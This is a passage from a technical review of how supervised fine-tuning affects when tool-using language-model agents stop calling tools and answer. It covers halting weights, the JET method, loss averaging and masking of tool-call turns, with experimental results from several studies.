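Brown and colleagues offer some support for the direction of the effect the formula predicts, again for the end of reasoning and not for tool calls. When they raised the weight on stop examples from 0.10 to 0.25, the average response fell from 2,904 to 2,356 tokens, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Their weights are below 1 partly because about half of their examples are stops. They also penalised changes to the model's other predictions, so the formula doesn't predict the exact size of the effect.

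Giving every token of a stop decision a weight of $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of stopping by $\lambda$ only once, even if the decision spans 40 tokens. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) writes the probability of an action as the product of its tokens' probabilities, which helps to show why. Suppose a turn starts with "Good", which is equally common before an answer and before another tool call. The weight makes "Good" a little more likely, and then makes the words that lead to an answer more likely after it. When we multiply these probabilities and add up all the ways to reach an answer, the odds of stopping have risen by a single factor of $\lambda$. This holds if the weight covers every token from the start of the turn to the point where the turn is clearly an answer. If the weighted passage starts later, the effect is smaller.

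Weighting tokens in the training loss can also make stopping rarer. DFT weights each token by the probability the model already assigns to it, so an unlikely token counts for less. Consider a single choice between stopping and continuing, where the demonstrations stop at rate $q$ and the model stops with probability $p$. The stop examples raise the stop score in proportion to $q\,p(1-p)$, and the continue examples lower it in proportion to $(1-q)\,p(1-p)$. If $q$ is below one half, the continue examples always have the larger effect, so the stop probability shrinks toward zero.

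Li, Liang and colleagues tried DFT on an agent that repairs software. It solved 40 of their test problems, while the same model without fine-tuning solved 54. They suggest that DFT suppresses important decisions, because these are often among the less likely tokens. Failure to stop could partly explain the lower score, but they don't report how the runs ended.

### How averaging the loss changes the stop rate

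Even without a halting weight, the way developers average the loss can change the stop rate a model learns. For example, one demonstration might have 4 tool-call turns and another 40, each followed by a final turn, with all turns the same length. If developers average the loss over all tokens in both trajectories, every turn has equal weight. Two of the 46 turns are stops, so a model that can't tell the turns apart learns a stop rate of 2/46, or 4.3 per cent.

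If developers average within each trajectory first, as *TriPhysBench* does, the two trajectories count equally, so each of the 5 turns in the short one has a weight of 1/5, and each of the 41 turns in the long one has a weight of 1/41. The learned stop rate is

$$
\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{41}\right) \approx 11\%
$$

A sampled run would reach 30 turns about 26 per cent of the time with the first method and about 3 per cent with the second, although both use the same demonstrations.

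Averaging within trajectories can change the best prediction, even though weights on a context don't, because a trajectory's weight depends on its length, which the model can't know in advance. After four tool calls, the short demonstration stops with a weight of 1/5 and the long one continues with a weight of 1/41. If the model can't tell these two situations apart, the averaging acts like a halting weight of 41/5, or 8.2, and raises the stop rate at that turn from 50 to 89 per cent. A greedy agent would then stop there every time, including on questions that need 40 tool calls.

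Developers may switch between these two kinds of averaging by accident. To save memory, training software often splits an update into small groups of trajectories, computes an average loss for each group, and averages the results. If each group contains one trajectory, every trajectory gets equal weight, whatever its length. Li, Liang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of learned tokens in the whole update. Two developers who train the same model on the same demonstrations could therefore get different stop rates because of a setting that neither chose with stopping in mind.

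## Giving the stop decision more weight in training

Choi and colleagues use a halting weight in a training method called Just-Enough Exploration Tuning (JET). JET also shortens the demonstrations and adds a passage that explains why the agent can stop, so we can't attribute all of its results to the weight.

### How JET prepares and weights a demonstration

Choi and colleagues first find the point in each recorded run at which the agent had read enough. Before the first tool call and after each one, they make the small model they are about to train answer the question three times without further tool calls. A run with 20 tool calls therefore needs 63 forced answers, three at each of 21 points. GPT-6 Luna scores each answer against a reference answer, or against the recorded run's final answer if no reference exists. The earliest point with the highest mean score is the "golden step".

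JET then cuts the run at the golden step. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes a rationale of two to four sentences that names the files and functions examined so far and states that they are enough. The best forced answer comes after this rationale. Suppose the agent in the timeout example finds the right line and then opens six more files to be sure. JET would remove those six calls and add a sentence such as "The settings file sets the timeout to 30 seconds, which answers the question." If the golden step is the last step, JET keeps the original ending.

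Finally, they fine-tune the model on these runs with a weighted version of the standard loss. The tokens in the last turn before the answer block, $H$, count $\lambda$ times, and all other tokens that the model wrote, $O$, count once:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{\lambda \sum_{t \in H} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \sum_{t \in O} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\lambda\,|H| + |O|}
$$

Here $|H|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of tokens in the two groups. Choi and colleagues set $\lambda = 5$. In the invented trajectory, where 40 of the 2,800 learned tokens carry the stop decision, this raises those tokens' share of the total weight from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent. Because the loss is divided by the sum of the weights, the weight of each remaining token falls by about 5 per cent.

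The golden steps are imprecise because the scores vary by chance. Suppose an agent has enough information after step 8 of 20, and nothing it reads later improves its answer. The highest score could still fall on any step from 8 to 20, and on average it would fall on step 14. Preferring the earliest step helps only when scores tie exactly. JET's demonstrations may therefore still contain much over-exploration, and a lucky early answer could make JET cut a run too soon. Choi and colleagues did not check the labels with human annotators.

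### What SFT and JET did to the number of tool calls

The experiments used two models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B, and two sets of questions about Python code repositories, SWE-QA-Pro (260 questions) and SWE-QA (720). The agents could search for text, view files and run read-only shell commands. Language models scored the answers for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, with a maximum of 50 points on SWE-QA-Pro and 100 on SWE-QA. Agents had at most 30 steps, enough for 29 tool calls and a forced answer.

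The table shows the average number of tool calls per question, with the score in brackets. The three trained agents learned from the same 1,000 Claude trajectories. Truncated SFT cuts these trajectories at the golden step but omits the rationale and the halting weight.

| Model and questions | Before training | SFT | Truncated SFT | JET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SWE-QA-Pro | 18.10 (30.88) | 22.66 (37.07) | 21.90 (36.52) | 16.72 (35.93) |
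| Qwen3, SWE-QA | 19.57 (36.50) | 22.18 (52.79) | 21.35 (51.83) | 15.90 (47.47) |
| Ministral, SWE-QA-Pro | 14.71 (35.84) | 23.74 (35.10) | 26.08 (37.02) | 19.10 (36.91) |
| Ministral, SWE-QA | 14.68 (46.27) | 22.37 (51.78) | 25.65 (54.22) | 18.36 (53.83) |

Plain SFT raised the number of calls in all four comparisons, by 13 to 61 per cent. The fine-tuned Ministral agent reached the step limit on about 40 per cent of questions, far more often than before training. These results are better evidence than any benchmark of finished models that SFT can make stopping worse. Ministral already made almost 15 calls per question before training, so its increase can't be explained by the model having previously answered without trying the tools. But SFT also greatly improved Qwen's answers, and some of the extra calls probably helped.

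Agents trained with JET made 18 to 28 per cent fewer calls than those trained with SFT and reached the limit 43 to 62 per cent less often. With Qwen, they made fewer calls than the untrained model, but with Ministral they made 25 to 30 per cent more. The cost of running the agents fell by more than the number of calls, because the model processes the whole record again at every turn. For Qwen on SWE-QA-Pro, calls fell by 26 per cent and cost fell by 36 per cent.

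The Qwen agent with plain SFT hit the limit on 86 SWE-QA-Pro questions. JET answered 64 of these before the limit, which leaves at most 22 where it also hit the limit. The largest reduction in limit hits that Choi and colleagues report is 62 per cent, which would still leave JET with about 33. JET must therefore have hit the limit on at least ten or so questions where the plain SFT agent stopped in time.

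JET lowered Qwen's score by 1.1 points on SWE-QA-Pro and 5.3 on SWE-QA. The SWE-QA drop is about a third of what SFT had gained there. On Ministral, JET scored higher than SFT, apparently because it answered more questions, not because its answers were better. The SFT agent gave no valid answer to 6 or 7 per cent of the questions, even when the scaffold forced it to answer, and the judge scored these near the minimum of 5 points. Without these questions, the SFT agent averages roughly 37 points on SWE-QA-Pro and 55 on SWE-QA, compared with 36.9 and 53.8 for JET.

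JET also works on an agent's own runs. After training on their own attempts at 400 other questions, the two models made 11 to 33 per cent fewer calls than before, and their scores fell by at most about one point. Choi and colleagues also gave the agents that had learned from Claude a second round of JET on their own runs. This brought calls to 43 to 45 per cent below plain SFT but lowered scores by another 0.9 to 5.3 points.

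Two methods that leave the model unchanged did worse. Budget Tracker shows the agent after each call how many of its 29 calls remain. With this count, the untrained Qwen model made 31 to 44 per cent more calls, apparently because the instructions recommend broad exploration while most of the budget is left. The number of calls changed by 6 per cent or less for Ministral and the fine-tuned agents.

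The other method, the autorater, has GPT-6 Luna read the record after every step and forces the agent to answer once Luna judges the information sufficient. On SWE-QA-Pro, this halved the calls of the Qwen agent with plain SFT, from 22.66 to 11.31, but lowered its score from 37.07 to 34.49, below JET's. Across the four comparisons with fine-tuned agents, the autorater either scored lower than JET or cost more. One possible reason for the lower scores is that an 8-billion-parameter model may need more information to answer than a strong model does. JET's labels avoid this mismatch because they depend on how well the small model itself can answer.

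### How much the halting weight contributes

Shortening the demonstrations wasn't enough by itself. Compared with plain SFT, truncated SFT reduced Qwen's calls by only 3 to 4 per cent and increased Ministral's by 10 to 15 per cent. The larger reductions under JET must come from the rationale, the weight or both.

Choi and colleagues separated the effect of the rationale from that of the extra weight only for Ministral, trained on its own runs and tested on 60 held-out questions. With the rationale but no extra weight ($\lambda = 1$), the agent made 12.20 calls per question, close to the number for Truncated SFT. Higher weights reduced the number further. This supports the halting weight, but the test was small, with one training run per setting. They also used the same 60 questions to choose $\lambda = 5$, and they didn't try the weight without the rationale.

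The second round of training also suggests that the effect depends on the model. When both methods started from the same Ministral agent, Truncated SFT led to 19.75 calls per question on SWE-QA-Pro and JET led to 12.95. For Qwen, the figures were 12.17 and 12.87, so the rationale and the weight did not reduce calls further.

The way Choi and colleagues selected the final models may slightly exaggerate the reductions. They kept the plain SFT version with the best validation score, but for JET they kept the best-scoring version among those that made fewer calls than SFT. However, truncated SFT had the same advantage and still made more calls than plain SFT on Ministral.

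One example shows what the training may have changed. Two Qwen agents, one trained with SFT and one with JET, were asked how tox, a tool for testing Python code, turns a name such as "py310" into the location of a Python program. After 11 calls, both had read the relevant code in two files. The SFT agent wrote "Now I have a good understanding of the system", but added that it would also check the helper scripts, and made 18 more calls before reaching the limit. Its answer scored 32 out of 50. The JET agent wrote that it had "a comprehensive understanding" and answered, scoring 41.

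Both agents stated that they understood the system, but the SFT agent then made another call, while the other agent answered. The researchers picked this single example, so it can't show how common the behaviour is, and they did not analyse which calls JET removes in general. But the example suggests that adding a statement of sufficiency to the demonstrations may not be enough if the model has also learned to continue after such statements.

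### Why a weight of 5 can make an agent stop too early

In a fully trained model, a halting weight of 5 raises a stop rate of 1/21 to 0.2. An agent that can't judge whether it has enough information would then make 4 tool calls on average instead of 20. In general, with $n$ calls per demonstration and a halting weight of $\lambda$, such an agent averages $n/\lambda$ calls. If the demonstrations are also cut to 12 calls each, the average falls to 2.4, and the agent would often answer before it had found the relevant file.

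The JET agents trained on Claude's runs made 16 to 19 calls on average, so they clearly didn't behave like this. But the weight can also cause early stops in an agent that partly knows when to stop. Under greedy decoding, which the evaluation used, a fully trained agent stops wherever the share of demonstrations that stop exceeds

$$
\frac{1}{1+\lambda}
$$

A weight of 5 therefore lowers the threshold from one half to one sixth. The agent may stop in situations where nearly five out of six demonstrations continued. This saves unnecessary calls if the demonstrators continued out of habit, but makes the agent stop too early if the task still required more calls.

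Qwen's lower score on SWE-QA with JET seems partly due to early stopping. Of the 5.3 points that JET lost compared with SFT, 2.2 were for completeness and only 0.7 for correctness, as we would expect if the agent had read too little. Truncated SFT lost only about one point in total, so truncation alone doesn't explain the loss. The rationale may also have changed how the agent writes its answers.

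Training an agent to stop before it has enough information can worsen its results. When Choi and colleagues cut Ministral's own runs at the halfway point instead of the golden step, its calls on SWE-QA-Pro fell from 14.7 to 6.8, but its score also fell, from 35.8 to 29.7. In Brown and colleagues' work on mathematical reasoning, a model trained on shuffled labels, which carry no information about when to stop, wrote 1,296 tokens per response and got 86.8 per cent of answers right. A model trained on correct labels wrote 2,356 tokens and got 93.6 per cent right. The comparison is rough because the shuffled version also used a higher stopping weight and different training traces.

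The best weight depends on how reliably the agent detects that it has enough information, which varies between models and datasets. Choi and colleagues tuned the weight, $\lambda$, on one model's runs and used it for both models and all training data. The same value could be too high for another model or dataset. To check, developers need to measure early stops as well as tool calls.

### What happens when other tokens get more weight

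Other researchers give extra weight to different parts of the trajectory, which sometimes works against stopping. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a software library that gives tool calls a weight of 2, reasoning and final text a weight of 1, and observations a weight of 0, on the grounds that a malformed call is a worse failure than imprecise prose. If 40 of the 120 tokens in each tool-call turn of the invented trajectory belong to the call itself, doubling their weight reduces the stop decision's share from 1.4 to 1.1 per cent.

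Whether the doubling changes the stop rate depends on where the model decides whether to stop. If it decides during its reasoning, stopping and continuing have the same weight at that point, so the doubling has little effect. If it goes straight to a call or an answer, the token that opens the call counts twice, which acts as a halting weight of one half. A stop rate of 1/21 then falls to 1/41, and an agent that can't tell whether it has enough information averages 40 calls instead of 20.

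The effect disappears if stopping is also a tool call. AgentTune's introductory example ends with an action called "finish", and if this is a tool call in the training data, it also gets a weight of 2. Lyngkhoi and colleagues' main result, a rise from 60 to 69 per cent on questions about legal contracts, came from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test these weights.

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BalanceSFT*, also emphasise tool calls. In their data, the reasoning before a call averages 351 tokens and the call itself only 31. They average the loss over each part separately and combine the two:

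$$
\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{call}}
$$

With the starting value of $\alpha = 0.7$, the tool call receives 30 per cent of the weight instead of 8 per cent, so each token in a call counts about 4.8 times as much as a token of reasoning. JET uses almost the same factor, but for stopping instead of calling tools.

Training also adjusts $\alpha$, and the easiest way to lower this loss through $\alpha$ is to give more weight to whichever part the model already predicts better. If a developer used the same method to balance stopping against everything else, training would shift weight away from stop decisions when the model predicted them badly, which a fixed halting weight would prevent.

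Giving tool calls extra weight in the loss does not necessarily make a model call tools indiscriminately. Hao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, and its score on tests where a function it needs is missing rose from 3.5 to 47 per cent. They also trained it on new, harder examples, so the change in the loss may not be the main reason for the improvement.

Li, Liang and colleagues vary the weight from turn to turn in a method called PG-SFT. The original model scores each recorded turn twice, once normally and once with a hint that reveals the turn's action. Training pulls the model strongly toward the recorded tokens if the hint makes them much more probable, and mostly keeps the model's original predictions if the hint makes little difference. Qwen3.5-4B trained with PG-SFT solved 59 of 89 software problems, the same number as with plain SFT. It answered 150 of 198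 science questions, compared with 133 after plain SFT and 151 before fine-tuning.

Li, Liang and colleagues then trained a model by applying the same average strength uniformly to every turn. It solved only 50 of the software problems and answered 140 of the science questions, although it did better than PG-SFT on a coding benchmark. So where the training signal goes can matter even at the same average strength, which is also the premise of a halting weight.

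PG-SFT isn't designed to favour stopping. If it affects stop and continue decisions equally, the model learns a stop rate between its original one and that of the demonstrations. That could help a model like Ministral, which stopped sooner before SFT than after, but the benchmarks for PG-SFT measure how many tasks are solved, not how runs end.

### Whether to train on one stop or several

JET teaches one stopping point per run and discards everything after it. Brown and colleagues keep what comes after. Their method, Settle, samples up to 40 pauses in a model's reasoning and checks what answer the model would give at each. Sampled pauses from the point where the answer no longer changes become examples of stopping, and earlier ones become examples of continuing. The equivalent for an agent would be to treat each turn after the golden step as another opportunity to stop.

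Settle reached 93.6 per cent accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. Standard SFT on the same reasoning, cut where the answer settled, reached 87.5 per cent with responses of almost the same length. These methods differ in both the loss and the number of stopping points, so Brown and colleagues tested placement separately. Accuracy was 93.4 per cent when they put all of the stop weight for each trace on its first good stopping point, and 94.2 per cent when they spread the same total weight over all the good points. This difference could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent interval includes zero and each version had only one training run.

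Settle penalises changes to the model's predictions at positions other than the labelled pauses, and this penalty mattered much more. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.03 per cent, because the model repeated the token that ends its reasoning or never gave an answer. JET has no such penalty, but it also trains on the tool calls and the final answer, which probably protects them. A developer who trained only on the decision to stop would lose that protection.

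Brown and colleagues came close to this by applying the standard loss only to the ending of each trace and the penalty to the reasoning before it. The trained model reached 88.2 per cent accuracy with 1,923 tokens per response, compared with about 94 per cent and 4,828 tokens for the original model. Its training included endings as targets but no explicit examples of continuing, and it seems to have stopped too soon.

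### Whether a bias at inference does the same work

Developers can also make stopping more likely without training, by adding a constant to the model's raw score for stopping each time it decides whether to stop. For a single choice, adding $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, has the same effect as a fully trained halting weight of 5. This bias is easy to adjust or remove, but it can't help the agent recognise when it has enough information. If the agent is equally likely to stop before and after it reads the settings file, the bias raises both probabilities equally.

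Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *Diagnosing and Calibrating Tool-Call Boundary Drift in Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, compared a bias of this kind with changes to training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate two teachers, one specialised in calling tools and the other in answering directly. The model learns mostly from the teachers' probabilities on text it wrote itself, so the method is not SFT on recorded trajectories. The trained model called a tool on 14.2 per cent of the examples it should have answered directly.

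Soft Clamp, which limits the influence of tokens where student and teacher disagree unusually strongly, was in some respects the most successful change to training. It reduced unnecessary calls to 9.0 per cent. The bias on the token that opens a tool call, tuned on validation data, achieved most of Soft Clamp's reduction in calls and loops in longer conversations. But it only partly matched Soft Clamp on making the necessary calls, avoiding invalid ones and ending with an answer.

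A later version of the paper, *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (2026), traces much of the problem to missing training signals. To save bandwidth, each teacher sends probabilities only for its 32 most likely tokens. On 99.6 per cent of the prompts that called for a direct answer, the answering teacher's list left out the token that opens a tool call, so the student got no signal to lower that token's probability. Restoring the signal at the start of the response reduced tool calls there from 13.4 to 3.1 per cent, but calls later in the response rose from 0.8 to 10.4 per cent, so the total hardly changed.

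Restoring the signal at every position reduced unnecessary calls to 3.7 per cent, but it also reduced necessary calls by 12.4 percentage points. The model's ability to tell when a call was needed, measured at the first token, barely improved (from 0.969 to 0.973, where 1 is perfect). So the correction mostly made the model less likely to call tools, much as a bias would. Giving the stop decision more weight could fail in the same way if the agent stops more often without getting better at judging when to stop.

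The shift to later calls also affects attempts to bias an agent toward stopping. If the bias applies only at the start of a turn, the agent can write a sentence first and then call a tool. Applying the bias wherever a call could begin also covers these later calls, but it may act too late. In the tox example, the SFT agent had already said it would check the helper scripts, so blocking the call would leave an answer that follows a promise to keep looking. Training can change what the agent writes before the call.

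Inference-time adjustments can also be too weak. Brown and colleagues tested one that raises the score of the token that ends a model's reasoning. They tried five strengths, and it shortened responses on their development problems by at most 0.3 per cent. Settle cut response length by about 40 per cent on the main test with almost no loss of accuracy, so training had an effect that this adjustment did not reproduce.

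Choi and colleagues did not compare JET with a decoding bias against tool calls. The comparison would take little work because the plain SFT agents already exist. Researchers could penalise the start of a tool call until an SFT agent makes as many calls as the JET agent, then compare their scores. If JET scored higher, its training would have taught the agent something about when to stop. If the scores were equal, a decoding setting would have been enough.

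## Masking tool-call turns during training

Besides using a halting weight to increase the stop decision's effect on the training loss, developers can reduce the effect of tool calls. They can do this by extending the loss mask, which already covers observations, to some of the model's own tool-call turns.

Developers mask tool-call turns in four ways, which have very different effects on stopping. They can mask every turn that contains a tool call, everything before the last turn, only the turns that a judge or an error message marks as bad, or only some of the tokens in each call.

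### Which tokens each mask leaves

Suppose the agent in the timeout example first opens a test file by mistake. After it answers, the user asks whether the timeout can be changed, and the agent replies from what it has already read. The table shows how many of the model's tokens stay in the loss. The partial mask in the last column removes only the arguments of each call, such as the search term or the file name, from the loss.

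| Model's turn | Standard SFT | All tool-call turns masked | Last turn only | Bad turn masked | Arguments masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for "timeout" | 41 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 24 |
| Opens a test file by mistake | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Opens the settings file | 36 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 20 |
| Answers "30 seconds" | 33 | 33 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Answers the follow-up | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 167 | 54 | 21 | 131 | 118 |

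Without the follow-up question, masking all tool-call turns and training only on the last turn would leave the same 33 tokens unmasked. But the two methods also differ when a recorded run doesn't end in an answer. If the step limit cut the run off, its last turn is a tool call, and training only on the last turn teaches the model to make that call and nothing else. If the scaffold ends runs through a stop tool, like the one in Strands Agents, masking every tool-call turn also masks the decision to stop.

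Oumi, a software library for training language models, has settings for some of these choices. The "all_assistant_turns" setting trains on everything the model wrote, including tool calls. The "final_assistant_turn" setting masks everything before the last response. The documentation describes it as suitable for single-turn completions, but agent runs have multiple turns. A proposed change to Oumi's code also included "assistant_turn_no_tools", which would train only on turns without tool calls, but the current code doesn't have this option. NVIDIA's *formatting utils* documents a similar function that restricts training to the final turn.

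Training only on the last turn doesn't always isolate the answer. Oumi's source code lists several model families, including Gemma 4 and GLM-4.5, whose text format places tool results inside the model's turn. For these models, the last turn can include tool calls as well as the answer.

### Why masking every tool call could restore stopping

In the invented trajectory, an agent that can't tell its turns apart learns to stop 4.8 per cent of the time, because 20 of the 21 turns are tool calls. If the mask removes all 20, the one stop is the only example left, and it pushes the stop rate up. The loss on the choice between stopping and calling a tool is then $-\ln p$, which keeps falling until the stop rate $p$ reaches 1.

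Masking tool-call turns has the same effect as raising the halting weight to infinity, except that the mask also removes the examples of continuing in situations where the demonstrations never stop. The loss therefore no longer trains the model to call a tool in its first turn. Whether the model does so depends on how it behaved before fine-tuning and on how much training on final turns changes its behaviour in earlier ones.

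A hypothetical example shows how delicate this is. Before fine-tuning, a model has a 2 per cent chance of stopping when it has read nothing and a 20 per cent chance when it has read enough. Suppose training multiplies the odds of stopping by the same factor in both situations.

| Factor on the odds of stopping | Stops after reading nothing | Stops after reading enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before fine-tuning) | 2% | 20% |
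| 36 | 42% | 90% |
| 396 | 89% | 99% |

With a factor of 36, an agent that always takes the likelier option correctly calls a tool when it has read nothing and answers when it has read enough. With a factor of 396, it answers immediately and never calls a tool. The loss is lower in the second case, so it can't be used to detect this failure. The number of updates and the learning rate determine how far the model moves, so they replace $\lambda$ in that role.

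A real model could do better than this, because the final turns it trains on follow observations that contain the answer, and it might learn to answer when it sees such observations. But the masked loss doesn't require it to, since a model that always answers immediately fits the data just as well. Consistent with this, the reasoning model that Brown and colleagues trained only on endings seems to have stopped too soon.

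Developers who want a milder effect can mask a random share of the tool-call turns. If they mask 80 per cent, four of the 20 calls remain on average, and the learned stop rate is about one in five, the same as with a halting weight of 5. This works in software that can only include tokens in the loss or leave them out. But unlike a halting weight, it removes 80 per cent of the model's training in writing tool calls.

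### What a full mask takes away

How much this lost practice matters depends on the original model. Ministral already called tools readily before Choi and colleagues fine-tuned it, so it might do well enough without more practice. But a full mask would not correct a model like the small Qwen in NVIDIA's tutorial, which answered in prose instead of calling a tool.

The mask also creates a mismatch between training and use. During training, the model writes its answer after reading what a stronger model found, but in use it has to answer from the results of its own searches, which may be worse. Because it learned to answer from good evidence and never had to decide that the evidence was insufficient, it may answer just as readily from poor evidence.

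Even after the tool-call turns are masked, most of the training signal has little to do with stopping. In the invented trajectory, masking cuts the number of tokens the model trains on from 2,800 to 400, which raises the stop decision's share from 1.4 to 10 per cent. The other 90 per cent teaches the model how to word its answers.

Masking every tool-call turn is therefore a proposed but unproven remedy for non-termination. To show that it works, researchers would need to train the same model on the same runs with and without the mask, then count how many of each model's runs reach the limit and how many end too early. The experiments described below test other masks and mostly measure task success.

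### Keeping the start of each call

One compromise is to keep the tokens that mark the output as a tool call in the loss and mask the rest of the call. The model still learns when to continue, but it isn't trained to write the arguments.

This compromise keeps the loss on the choice to continue and drops part of the loss on wording, to use Brown and colleagues' split. It therefore doesn't change the stop rate that a fully trained model learns, which is still 1/21 for an agent that can't tell its turns apart. It can only help a model that learns the decision too slowly, and probably not by much. If each call in the invented trajectory has 40 tokens and the mask keeps five of them, the stop decision's share of the tokens the model is trained on rises from 1.4 to 1.9 per cent.

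Masking the reasoning before each call as well would raise the share to 8 per cent, but it could remove the decision that the compromise is meant to keep. An agent's reasoning often contains its decision to continue, for example when the agent writes that it should check one more file. If the mask covers such sentences but not "the settings file answers the question", the model trains only on reasoning that leads to stopping, which has nearly the same effect as a full mask. To avoid this, the mask has to start after the point where the turn is clearly a tool call.

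Some older evidence suggests that the first tokens of a call matter most. *TL-Training* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looked at cases where two tool-using models chose the wrong tool. Between a third and a half of the wrong names began like the right one. When the researchers corrected the first wrong token by hand, the model could complete the name correctly. Their training method therefore gives extra weight to the first token of a tool's name and to later tokens where similar names diverge.

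This weight mainly affects which tool the model calls, because in most formats a marker opens the call before the tool's name appears. In formats where the turn starts with the name, the weight would also make the model stop less often, as AgentTune's extra weight on calls can.

### What happened when researchers masked parts of calls

Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, compared masking parts of tool calls with masking whole calls. Like Shen and colleagues, they used distillation on the model's own runs rather than SFT. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training made a token more likely if the larger teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise.

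Kong and colleagues trained the student on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and tested it on τ²-bench, where an agent serves customers and sometimes has to ask them for information. When training masked only the markers that open and close a call, 4,424 of the student's 15,441 calls in the test (29 per cent) were not valid JSON, the format that calls must follow. When training masked whole calls, 33 of 11,905 (0.3 per cent) were invalid.

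A likely explanation is that the original model could already write valid calls, and masking whole calls mostly preserved that skill. Training on the contents without the markers seems to have damaged it. This is a reason to be careful with partial masks in general, but it doesn't test the compromise above, which trains on the opening of the call and masks the contents.

The same experiment includes a decision that resembles stopping. To ask a customer for information, the agent has to write a message without making a tool call, because the scaffold doesn't deliver messages that come with one. The untrained model almost always got this right. After 20 training updates on the household game, 97 per cent of the outputs in which it seemed to ask for something also contained a tool call, so the customer never saw the question.

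| Training on the household game | Requests that also contain a call | Customer tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 97.1% | 11.5% |
| Call markers masked | 99.4% | 4.9% |
| Whole calls masked | 99.7% | 3.0% |
| 5% of tokens masked, chosen with the teacher's help | 24.3% | 29.9% |

Neither mask on the calls fixed the problem. The mask that helped was chosen by comparing the teacher before and after its own training on the game. It removed the 5 per cent of tokens whose probability had fallen most, or risen least. Ordinary text outside the calls made up 98 per cent of the removed tokens, compared with 90 per cent of all tokens. The markers that open a call were almost four times as likely as the average token to be removed, but masking every opening marker hadn't helped. This suggests that the text before the call contributed to the habit of calling tools.

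These results may not carry over to SFT. SFT makes every token it trains on more likely, so masking a call stops training from reinforcing it. In distillation, the teacher's feedback can also make a call less likely. In the runs that Kong and colleagues analysed, 88 per cent of the feedback, measured by its strength, was negative. Masking a call there may often have removed feedback that would have reduced tool calling, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

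### Masking only the turns judged bad

Selective masks keep most of the model's practice with tools. The evidence for them is better, but it concerns task success and not stopping.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used such a mask to learn from failed attempts at software repair. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled each step of 5,000 failed runs as good, harmful or unnecessary. The researchers masked the harmful steps, about 7 per cent of the total, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest together with 5,000 successful runs. The model solved 32.2 per cent of the test problems, compared with 30.9 per cent when trained on the successful runs alone and 28.5 per cent when trained on all 10,000 runs without the mask.

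The gain of 1.3 points over training on successful runs alone is only slightly larger than the average difference of 1.1 points between two models that differed only in their random seed. The share of solved problems fell to 29.4 per cent when Slinko and colleagues masked the steps labelled harmful in successful runs as well.

Steps labelled "unnecessary" stayed in the loss. This label covers redundant exploration and repeated actions, so the method still trains the model on over-exploration. The labels aren't accurate enough to mask these steps as well. The researchers labelled 444 steps by hand to check Claude's labels, and found that Claude had identified only 22 per cent of the unnecessary steps. Only 25 per cent of the steps it called unnecessary really were.

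A judge may be better at choosing which turns to mask if it knows the answer. *Iris* (AllSpark Team, 2026) trains web-search agents with poor turns masked, such as redundant searches and calls to tools that don't exist. The judge sees the question, the reference answer and a few surrounding turns. Because a search that looks wasteful may have been a reasonable attempt, the team masks at most 10 per cent of the turns in a run. In a run with 20 calls, that is two turns. Even if both are tool calls, the stop rate for an agent that can't tell its turns apart rises only from 4.8 to 5.3 per cent. The Iris agents did very well on search benchmarks, but their training included extensive data filtering and reinforcement learning, so their scores don't show how much the mask contributed.

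Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) masked far more in *ATLAS*. They had GPT-4o select up to 30 per cent of the steps in each run as the most important, and masked the rest. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ten kinds of task, including games, online shopping and tool use. It averaged 65.9 on these tasks, compared with 60.5 after training on every step and 27.7 before training. On four kinds of task that weren't in the training data, it scored 38.4, compared with 36.2 after training on every step.

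So a model can learn to act well with a loss on fewer than a third of the steps, which makes the lost practice look less serious, at least when only some of the steps are masked. But the choice of steps matters, because the scores fell to 53.2 and 22.1 when the researchers instead kept the 30 per cent of steps that the original model predicted least well.

The effect on stopping depends mainly on whether the selection includes the final turn. In a run with 20 calls and an answer, 30 per cent is six steps. If the answer is one of them, an agent that can't tell its turns apart learns to stop at a rate of one in six. If the answer is left out, the run provides no example of stopping. GPT-4o selected plans, key observations, decisive actions and self-corrections, and a final answer may not fit any of these categories. The scores don't show whether final answers were selected, because runs in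 these environments continue until the task is complete or the limit is reached, so an agent may not always have to decide to stop.

In *ClueFlow*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) explicitly include the final turn in training. They trace a correct answer back to the searches that supplied the evidence and the turns in which the agent recorded it, and train on each of these turns with the exact text the agent had seen. This matched the accuracy of training on every turn in that way, with about 30 per cent of the training tokens. They also train on other turns from successful runs, but group them so that the model doesn't reread the same history for each one. The token saving therefore doesn't mean that they masked 70 per cent of the turns.

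A sensible mask can make an agent less likely to stop when it is applied to runs with a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues keep the useful searches from these runs but leave out the answer to avoid teaching it, so the runs give the model examples of continuing but none of stopping. If five such searches are added to a successful run with 20 calls, stops fall from one in 21 decisions to one in 26. Slinko and colleagues' method has the same effect whenever the judge labels the submission of a failed repair as harmful. Not training on the stop may be right if the agent gave up too soon, but it makes non-termination more likely if the agent already stops too rarely.

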